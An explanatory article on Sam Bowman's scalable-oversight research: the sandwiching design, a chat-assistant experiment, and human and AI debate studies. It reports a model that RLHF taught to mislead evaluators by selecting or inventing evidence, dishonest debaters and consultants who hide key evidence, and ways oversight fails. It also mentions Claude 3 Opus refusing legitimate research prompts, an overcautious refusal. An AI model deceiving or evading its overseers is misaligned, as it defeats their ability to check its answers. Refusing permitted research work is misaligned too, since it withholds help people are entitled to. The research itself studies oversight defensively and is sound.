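# Sam Bowman's research on scalable oversight at NYU and Anthropic

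## Scalable oversight and the sandwiching test

Samuel R. Bowman researches language models. He joined the faculty of New York University (NYU) in 2016 and became known for his benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. His colleague Nicholas Schiefer says of benchmarks in their joint interview *Intelligence Testing* that Bowman "invented about half of those". Bowman has been on leave from NYU since the summer of 2022 and works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He later moved on to testing whether new models there behave as intended.

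Much of his work since then concerns scalable oversight, which means reliably supervising an AI system even when it knows more or can do more than its supervisor. For example, a user who asks a model about contract law because they don't know the subject will have trouble noticing mistakes in the answer. If the model also outperforms lawyers, they will have trouble noticing its mistakes too.

The standard way of training chat assistants has this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes RLHF as the "easy-case version" of oversight, because it works reasonably well as long as people can recognise a good answer. When they can't, the training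 rewards whatever looks right to them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Bowman co-authored, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each one. RLHF with a reward model built from general chat preferences raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The model had become better at defending its mistakes, for instance by selecting or inventing supporting evidence. Evaluators with an hour per answer would probably have caught more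 of these mistakes, but human ratings usually come from people working under time pressure.

Bowman expected RLHF for truthfulness to become less reliable as models grew more capable. In the post announcing his Alignment Research Group at NYU, he argued that it teaches present-day models roughly to try to tell the truth, but that a model with enough awareness of who is training it might instead learn to "say things your developers believe, whether or not they're true". When the developers are right, both habits produce the same answers, so ratings can't distinguish them.

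One proposed remedy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, each attacking the other's case, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The judge only has to understand a flaw when the opposing debater points it out, rather than find it unaided. The method works if honest arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Bowman's groups later tested whether they do, using human debaters at NYU and trained models.

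### The sandwiching design

To test whether debate or any other technique works, researchers need a case where the supervisor knows less than the model but someone else can check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described how to set one up in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), using health advice as her example. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like a random internet user. The problem was how people who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had it.

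Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and one more capable, and looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who can't program would try to train a coding model to the standard software engineers reach, and people fluent in only one of two languages would try the same with a translation model. The help might come from models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, from splitting a problem among many people, or from better training of the human raters. She wanted the work to start early so that researchers would encounter serious failures while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

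Nobody had yet tried this when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into a protocol with three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack knowledge or skill that it requires.
- The model has most of that knowledge or skill, but does not reliably apply it.
- The experts can do the task themselves. They stay out until the end, and the non-experts may not consult them or anything they have written.

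The work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways to get the model to perform well, stopping when they are convinced that it does. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique based on that comparison and have the non-experts try again. They want a technique reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt without an expert evaluation, because no one could provide one for a model that outperforms every expert.

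The non-experts are supposed to fix a failure of alignment rather than capability, and the paper defines both in practical terms. A system is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention gets it to perform well, such as further training on a modest amount of good data or a few worked examples in the prompt. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. The definition doesn't require the model to have intentions. Bowman made the same distinction in a podcast episode with Potts (2023), one of his former doctoral supervisors. He said that developers teach a model how language and the world work, and also have to communicate what they want from it. Potts objected that this sounded like everyday machine learning. Bowman replied that the term "alignment" becomes most useful when people think ahead to a system that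 already knows how to do everything they want and still doesn't do it.

For their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to a fixed model but not retrain it or look inside it, and a dataset with known answers replaced the experts. The researchers argue that little is lost by fixing the model, since answers that people reliably extract by conversation could later serve as training data. Removing the experts is a greater limitation, because it confines the test to questions with one clear answer and leaves no measure of how well the model would have done under expert supervision. Some later work has kept an expert in the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it drafts software requirements, and an expert assesses how closely the document matches what the user intended. Even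 with an expert, the design needs a task on which qualified people broadly agree. It suits law and medicine better than disputes about values, where no panel could settle whether the non-experts had succeeded.

Sandwiching is also slow. Each question can take a participant tens of minutes, and setting up a study with people usually takes weeks. On 13 July 2022 Bowman published a post on "artificial sandwiching", asking when a weaker model could stand in for the human non-expert. A small model might judge a debate between two stronger ones, or a model that can read only a short stretch of text might question one that has the whole document. Such a trial takes hours. But if the weak and strong models are small and large versions of the same assistant, they have no conflicting aims, and the weak one does best by handing the question over and copying the answer, so no oversight takes place. Experimenters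 may have to add the conflict deliberately, though debate already includes it because one side has to argue for a wrong answer. Bowman still prioritized human participants in his own work, but copying turned out to be a problem there too.

### The chat experiment

The 2022 experiment tested the simplest technique available, which was to let people talk to the model however they liked. It used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws on practice exams for school, university and professional students, in subjects from mathematics to law. QuALITY, which Bowman's NYU group built, has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and is designed so that skimming isn't enough. Participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model received the full text.

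The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. The data-labelling company Surge AI hired five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, stating a confidence level every time. For comparison, the model also answered alone, prompted in several ways. The strongest method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times, used a preference model from the RLHF training to pick the best attempt, and took the answer that followed from it.

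| | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy (%) | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, best baseline | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
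| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

People using the assistant beat the best model baseline by about ten points on both tasks, and beat their unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. They still scored well below the expert estimates.

According to their notes, participants working on MMLU came to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking the question itself, to avoid being swayed early by a wrong answer. They also often reset the chat, which erased the assistant's memory of the conversation. The assistant rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake could affect all its later answers, and resetting let participants test its claims afresh. One participant, answering a question about a restriction in a property deed, asked what each legal term meant, reset the chat, asked the whole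 question, got a consistent answer and was right. On QuALITY, where the time limit ruled out much of this, participants asked for quotations and then searched the story to check that they were real.

Cross-examination exposes inconsistent answers but helps much less when the assistant is consistently wrong. Another question was about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The assistant favored democratic or participative leadership in three separate conversations, and the participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

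### Confidence and the combined vote

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If people are right 39% of the time when they claim 42%, that group has a gap of 3 percentage points. The assistant raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy justified, and calibration got worse. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy of 76.8%, and calibration improved. One plausible reason is that QuALITY participants could check what the assistant told them against the story, while MMLU participants had no text to check it against.

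The combined vote merges several participants' answers into one. It treats each participant's confidence as the probability of their chosen answer and splits the remainder equally among the other three. Each answer's score is the product of the probabilities that all the participants give it. Suppose one person is 99% sure of A and two others are each 60% sure of B. The first person gives B a probability of about 0.0033, and the other two each give A about 0.133.

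- Score for A: 0.99 × 0.133 × 0.133 ≈ 0.018
- Score for B: 0.0033 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.001

A wins by nearly fifteen to one, even though most people chose another answer. The rule has the advantage that someone who is only guessing barely affects the result. But it treats people's judgments as independent evidence, and here everyone had consulted the same assistant. One plausible falsehood could lead several of them to the same confident mistake, and the multiplication would then make the combined vote even more confident in it. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and was right on 81% of those. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. That makes about 16 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY, where well-calibrated 99% confidence would produce about one on each.

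### Limits and later tests

These figures exclude two of the ten participants. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on timed QuALITY, both above the model's best result, so the researchers did not count them as non-experts. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still far below the assisted scores. But excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

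The interface also showed the correct answer after each question. Participants learned few facts from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, but they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. A real supervisor of a stronger model would have no answer key to help decide when a method is good enough to rely on.

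Bowman and colleagues concluded from their experiment that existing models and datasets are good enough for experiments of this kind. They wrote that the results do not justify using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems, partly because participants were sometimes highly confident in wrong judgments. Four years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

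Even the ten-point advantage over the model may reflect a simple strategy rather than skilful questioning. Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise taken the model's word. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 conversations with data that Bowman supplied. On MMLU, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and a replication by the original team showed the same pattern. This fits the simple strategy, but it doesn't prove that questioning the assistant did harm, because harder questions probably invite longer conversations.

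People who knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model on everything else, with the model right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 76%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%. This estimate is too favorable to copying, because people can't always tell which answers they know and the model is probably weaker on questions that people find hard. Still, copying can explain the gain on MMLU without any cross-examination of the model. The paper also treated the team's advantage as preliminary evidence that the model was misaligned, meaning that it had abilities that plain prompting failed to bring out. That evidence is weaker if the extra knowledge came from the people. The QuALITY results fit the paper's interpretation somewhat better. The same calculation gives 72%, against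 an observed 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and its outcome. With only 100 questions, though, a five-point difference could be chance.

Recchia and colleagues ran a new study on subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, chosen so that the model answered exactly three correctly, and advised them to use the questioning tactics from 2022. Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, below the 75% participants would have scored by copying the model every time. In a further study, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

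The problem is worse with stronger models. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people worked through MMLU questions with two newer models. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o, the stronger of the two, did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Users left out parts of the question or phrased it ambiguously, and the model made few mistakes for them to catch. Chang and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy when forced to reply with a single letter is a poor predictor of its performance in conversation. The 2022 direct-question baseline used single-letter replies, so it may have understated what the assistant could do, although the baseline with written-out reasoning partly corrects for this.

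In the 192-person study, half the participants read arguments that the model had written for both answers before they started to chat with it. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight.

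## NYU's debate experiments with human debaters

Bowman's NYU group published its first debate experiment in the spring of 2022, some months before the chat experiment, and made a second attempt later that year. The group found no benefit in either. Both were early steps toward sandwiching, in which the experts had more time to read than the non-experts. The group tested whether arguments written by people who had read a whole QuALITY story could lead a reader with little time to the right answers. It paid people to write the arguments because language models handled long texts poorly at the time.

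### Two null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers for the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The team reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. A writer argued for one option in up to 500 characters and attached one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those assigned a wrong answer had a reason to mislead. The writers produced 2,944 arguments, half for wrong answers.

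The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with each story. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both excerpts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the respondents said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because one argument in each pair supported a wrong answer.

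The writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case, which debate depends on. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman called the finding "a very slight update" toward thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. In the comments, Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and thought it would be significant evidence about debate if they couldn't. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments, doubted that debate would work reliably on questions about subtext, because readers often can't say which words gave them an impression and so can't defend it.

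The second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added one round of rebuttal, in which new writers countered the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers among 32 freelancers who had taken part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgment, answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. For comparison, they also answered questions with only the story and excerpts.

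After the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, abstaining on the rest. With no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The team then changed the rewards to favor abstaining below 75% confidence. Under the new rewards, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, because the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

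### The 2023 protocol

In the next study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. The 19 participants, who both debated and judged, were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, where most people who skim the story choose a wrong answer. The team also dropped questions that people could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

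A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and states a probability for each.
2. Two debaters, who have the full story, write opening statements at the same time, each for an assigned answer. Neither sees the other's statement first.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, states new probabilities, and decides whether to continue.
4. If the debate continues, debater A replies, then debater B, and the judge decides again.

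Each speech was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could quote selectively but not invent a passage. It also withheld the speeches until both were ready, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer and the delay would have revealed who they were.

The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally puts on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the right answer scores −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer, p is only 10% and the score is −3.42. Guessing 50/50 at once scores −1.

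Because the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes, judges do best over many debates by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a lower score from stating 60% or 90% than from stating 70%. The penalty of 0.05 per round discourages judges from continuing until they have seen the whole story, but it is small enough that a judge at 90% should accept it for another round that would raise their confidence to 92%. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to the answer they defended, with no penalty for length, so a losing debater had no reason to end the debate sooner. Judges were paid by the hour, so scores counted only toward a leaderboard.

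### Consultancy

In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single consultant who has read the story argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant for as long as they like, under the same scoring rule as in debate. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so a round contains as much text as a round of debate. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is right, so a dishonest consultant can't just refuse to answer questions without looking suspicious.

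Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person who can't check the facts has to judge a single unreliable expert. A model trained with RLHF may drift into misleading people, whereas the experimenters instruct the consultant to mislead the judge half the time. An ordinary assistant might give the right answer far more than half the time. An advantage over consultancy is therefore evidence that debate copes better with a deceptive expert, but weaker evidence about whether it beats RLHF as developers normally use it.

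### Results

The team collected 413 sessions with human judges. In some of them OpenAI's GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy (%) | Average score | Calibration error | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84 | −0.89 | 11 | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | −1.24 | 17 | 4.0 | 402 |
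| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78 | −1.20 | 16 | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80 | −1.16 | 17 | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would reach about 92.5% accuracy, because the debaters, who had read the stories, considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong.

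The average scores look worse than the accuracies. Judges in human debate scored only 0.11 higher than they would have by immediately guessing 50/50, and judges in the other three conditions scored lower than that guess. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. In human consultancy it lowered the average score by about 0.2 at most, so judges would have averaged about −1.04 without it. If they had stated 74% confidence every time, matching their actual accuracy, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The difference came from being too confident when they were wrong. Debate judges were also overconfident, but less so: when they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

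Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74% and about half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right in roughly 88% of the honest cases. If judges remained as accurate with both honest and dishonest consultants, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy once consultants were honest about 86% of the time. This estimate is rough because judges would probably trust such consultants more and catch a smaller share of their lies.

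GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges often saw through its attempts at deception, but when it argued honestly they wondered whether they had missed a lie. As a debater, it repeated its own quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. Judges were no more accurate in its debates than in its consultancies.

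### Why the 2022 and 2023 results differ

Differences in setup may explain the earlier null results. In 2022 judges could read part of the story, for 90 seconds in the first study and up to five minutes in the second. They may have learned enough from it and the excerpts to have little use for the arguments. In 2023 judges depended entirely on what the debaters told them. Most of the 2023 judges were also experienced competitive debaters, and the team met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Judges could question both sides, and a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie.

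The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Both answers can be right, since arguments might add nothing to good excerpts even if a second debater helps by supplying important excerpts that a lone consultant leaves out.

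### Argument or evidence

It is unclear whether debate worked in 2023 because of the debaters' arguments, their quotations, or both. The team ran no condition in which judges saw the quotations without the arguments.

Debates revealed less of the story to judges than consultancies did, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The researchers suggest that consultants have to quote more because their claims carry little weight without evidence. In a debate, a claim gains weight when the opponent has a chance to refute it and doesn't.

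But which passages judges see may matter more than how many. An honest debater can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would hide. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent who supplied that evidence without commentary might have prevented many of these mistakes. The 2022 finding that excerpts helped and arguments didn't is consistent with this, although judges in that study could also consult the story.

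In one debate that the researchers chose as an illustration, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the tempting wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice taken from the Cubans into a stolen car, and another in which the authorities find it. The judge ended at 99% for the right answer, partly because the other debater hadn't contested this evidence. Both the quotations and the lack of a rebuttal seem to have mattered, and their effects are hard to separate. In a human consultancy on the same question, the judge heard only the case for the wrong answer and did not reach the right one.

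Showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments would test this directly. If accuracy stayed near 84%, debate would mainly be a way of finding evidence. That would still be useful, but there would be less reason to expect debate to work on questions that quotations can't settle.

### Would more skilled debaters help?

Michael and colleagues argue that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. Replacing GPT-4 with human experts raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the humans in more than skill, because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it unusually bad at deception.

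The researchers' other evidence comes from reviewing the 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies that judges got wrong. They often found several causes for a single error. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Requiring another round in those cases would give the opponent a chance to reply. The withholding of evidence in consultancy is harder to fix, because a better consultant would probably hide it better.

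The authors concede that more skill would also help dishonest debaters. Their error analysis can't show which side would gain more, because it covers only debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and so it finds opportunities that the honest side missed. In some of the 130 debates that judges got right, the dishonest side may have lost because of equally serious mistakes, but finding them would mean inventing a better deception and guessing whether the judge would have believed it. The authors therefore want to train AI debaters that search much harder for winning strategies, including dishonest ones.

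### How strong is the evidence?

On 17 November 2023, habryka linked to the paper on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One commenter called it "a de-facto negative result" because the effect was small and only one of the comparisons between conditions was significant, at p = 0.04. Julian Michael replied that he considered the result positive and thought his co-authors did too. They had expected in advance that human debate and human consultancy would differ and treated this as the main comparison, so they did not correct for multiple comparisons. He added that each debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small, and that a persistent judge makes consultancy hard to beat.

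The commenter was right that the main result is fragile. One more wrong judgment among the 154 debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. But "negative" goes too far, because human debates also took significantly fewer rounds than the other conditions, and their judges had better scores and calibration. Dan Valentine, who worked on a later debate study, reported that a GPT-4 judge reading the same human transcripts was also more accurate on debates than on consultancies. This makes it less likely that the difference came from which people judged which sessions, although it doesn't rule out differences between the debaters or the questions.

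Such differences are a concern because the team did not collect all four conditions over the same months. Human debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June and added the GPT-4 debaters in July. The participants also changed over that time. Judges in the later sessions had more general experience, which should have helped consultancy, but they had practiced longest on debates. When the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). They did not adjust for who was debating.

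The best judges also worked on the study. In the forum discussion, a co-author said that he and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. He guessed that more careful judges could bring accuracy to at least 90%. Without those 36 debates, accuracy falls to about 80%. It would be unfair to compare this with consultancy's 74%, which may include sessions that the same two people judged. Still, typical judges probably did somewhat worse than the overall figure.

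The gap in knowledge between judges and debaters was also small, since it was limited to one short story. Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) gave the harder example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A supervisor reading such a report may lack the skill to follow the argument, or may start with a strong opinion. In the NYU debates, by contrast, the judge's initial probabilities were nearly always close to 50/50.

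Harder questions may also make it easier for dishonest debaters to hide a mistake. In earlier debates at OpenAI about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem, but their debaters could usually settle a question with a few quotations.

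## Debate between trained AI models

The best debaters in NYU's 2023 study were people who had practiced for months. Meanwhile, Bowman's groups at NYU and Anthropic were working on replacing them with language models trained to win debates. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a December 2023 talk, he said he wanted a method that gets models to correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. A tentative answer to such a question is of little use because nobody can tell whether to rely on it. Bowman was therefore willing to let many debates end undecided, as long as judges were right when they did decide.

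### The Bowman–Lanham agenda

Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, set out the protocol in a working draft in 2023. Its main features are:

- Two debaters, usually copies of the same model, argue for the two possible answers to a question.
- Nobody prescribes a structure. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge learns what kinds of debate lead to accurate decisions.
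- The judge evaluates the whole argument, in a single continuous transcript.
- The judge, usually a person, trains extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters know.
- The debaters improve through self-play, competing against copies of themselves.
- The judge can leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

Debaters should back up their factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or runnable code. Even if one side argues much better, the judge should stay at 50/50 until that side has fully justified its answer. Bowman considered this rule somewhat redundant with having an opponent, but he wanted both. Without an opponent, the method would rely entirely on the judge never missing a flaw.

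The agenda differs from the 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei mainly in how much the judge has to examine. In the 2018 version, debaters can narrow a dispute down to one point and have the judge decide only that. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. There are a million claims at the bottom, but debaters who pick one disputed claim at each level reach a single bottom claim in six steps. The judge in the agenda would have to follow the entire case, which is impossible with a million claims. Bowman and Lanham accepted that some questions would become very hard or impossible to resolve, in return for a less brittle process. When everything depends on one disputed step, a dishonest debater can win with a tangled argument like those Barnes and Christiano saw at OpenAI. A judge who is free not to decide can reject such an argument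 without knowing where it goes wrong.

### Training debaters at Anthropic

Ansh Radhakrishnan led an early test of these ideas at Anthropic in 2023, with versions of the company's Claude 2 model as both debaters and judge. As in NYU's 2023 study, only the debaters could read the QuALITY story, and software checked their quotations. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier attempts models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. Training repeated the following steps:

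1. The debater model writes one argument for answer A and another for answer B.
2. The judge reads both and gives each answer a raw score, called a logit.
3. A's debater receives A's logit minus B's as its reward. B's debater receives the same number with the opposite sign.
4. On a share of the questions, the judge also trains on the correct answer.

If d is A's logit minus B's, the judge's confidence in A is

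P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 1.1 means the judge is 75% confident in A, so A's debater gets +1.1 and B's gets −1.1. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge, so they can train on questions whose answers nobody knows. Training the judge does require known answers, so the plan was to train judges in fields where people can check the answers and then use them in harder fields. Bowman called it a big open question whether the judges' skill would carry over.

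Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed near 67%. The first judge was therefore learning to use the arguments, not just to guess from the wording of the questions. The debaters also improved by about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead that should win about 64% of the time.

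However, the accuracy figures for each stage of the judge's training average over weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise reflects a better judge. Accuracy did not clearly increase with the strength of the debaters, although debate is supposed to work better as they become more skilled. Accuracy was also lower when the dishonest debater was the stronger of the two. The fully trained judge handled such mismatches better than earlier versions did, but they still clearly reduced its accuracy.

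Later work gave better evidence that stronger debaters help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes, Bowman and colleagues again hid the text from the judge. With debates, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, also made judges better at identifying the truth.

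In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) at NYU trained the judge first and then the debaters. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. Reading a case for both answers seems to have helped the judge more than the rebuttals did.

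### Harder questions

QuALITY becomes less useful as debates get longer. Debaters quote the story in every turn, so eventually the judge can read most of it and ignore the arguments. The stories are also available online, so experimenters have to keep judges off the internet. Bowman wanted questions that careful judges would still need the debaters to answer, even with hours to spend and every ordinary resource available.

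His NYU group built GPQA for this purpose, in a project led by David Rein. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Many questions depend on practical knowledge that papers rarely mention, such as the color of an intermediate product in a reaction. In late 2023 GPT-4 scored 39% with a search tool, so models were not yet good enough to debate the questions.

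AI models now outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially difficult GPQA questions. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, compared with 65% for PhD-level experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard had reached 95.45% by September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

GPQA no longer fits the original sandwiching design because the best models now outscore the experts. The answer key can still replace the experts, as it did in the 2022 chat experiment, but a participant could now score about 96% on Diamond by copying the model, leaving only about seven questions on which oversight could improve the result. Debate with assigned sides avoids this problem because the judge can't copy two debaters who disagree. Researchers can therefore still use GPQA to test whether non-experts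 can tell which of two capable debaters is right.

In 2024 Bowman's NYU group tested a different gap in expertise by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about code. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. They heard either two models arguing for opposite answers or one consultant. In each of two pilots, five people judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo on easy problems, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones.

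The models argued poorly for wrong answers. In one case, the consultant had to argue that a function counting the sentences that begin with the word "I" returned 1 for the text "Hello world". The consultant appealed to an "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of the code, which made the judge suspicious. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if its instructions hinted that it should mislead anyone, so the researchers removed those instructions. On the harder problems, models made too many mistakes even when defending the right answer. Judges did so well with lone consultants that debate had little deception to counter. The group dropped the project in that form but did not count the results as evidence against debate.

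### When debate helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

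Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. A single critique produced the gains, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. As in the NYU self-play study, an independent second view seems to have mattered more than the exchange that followed.

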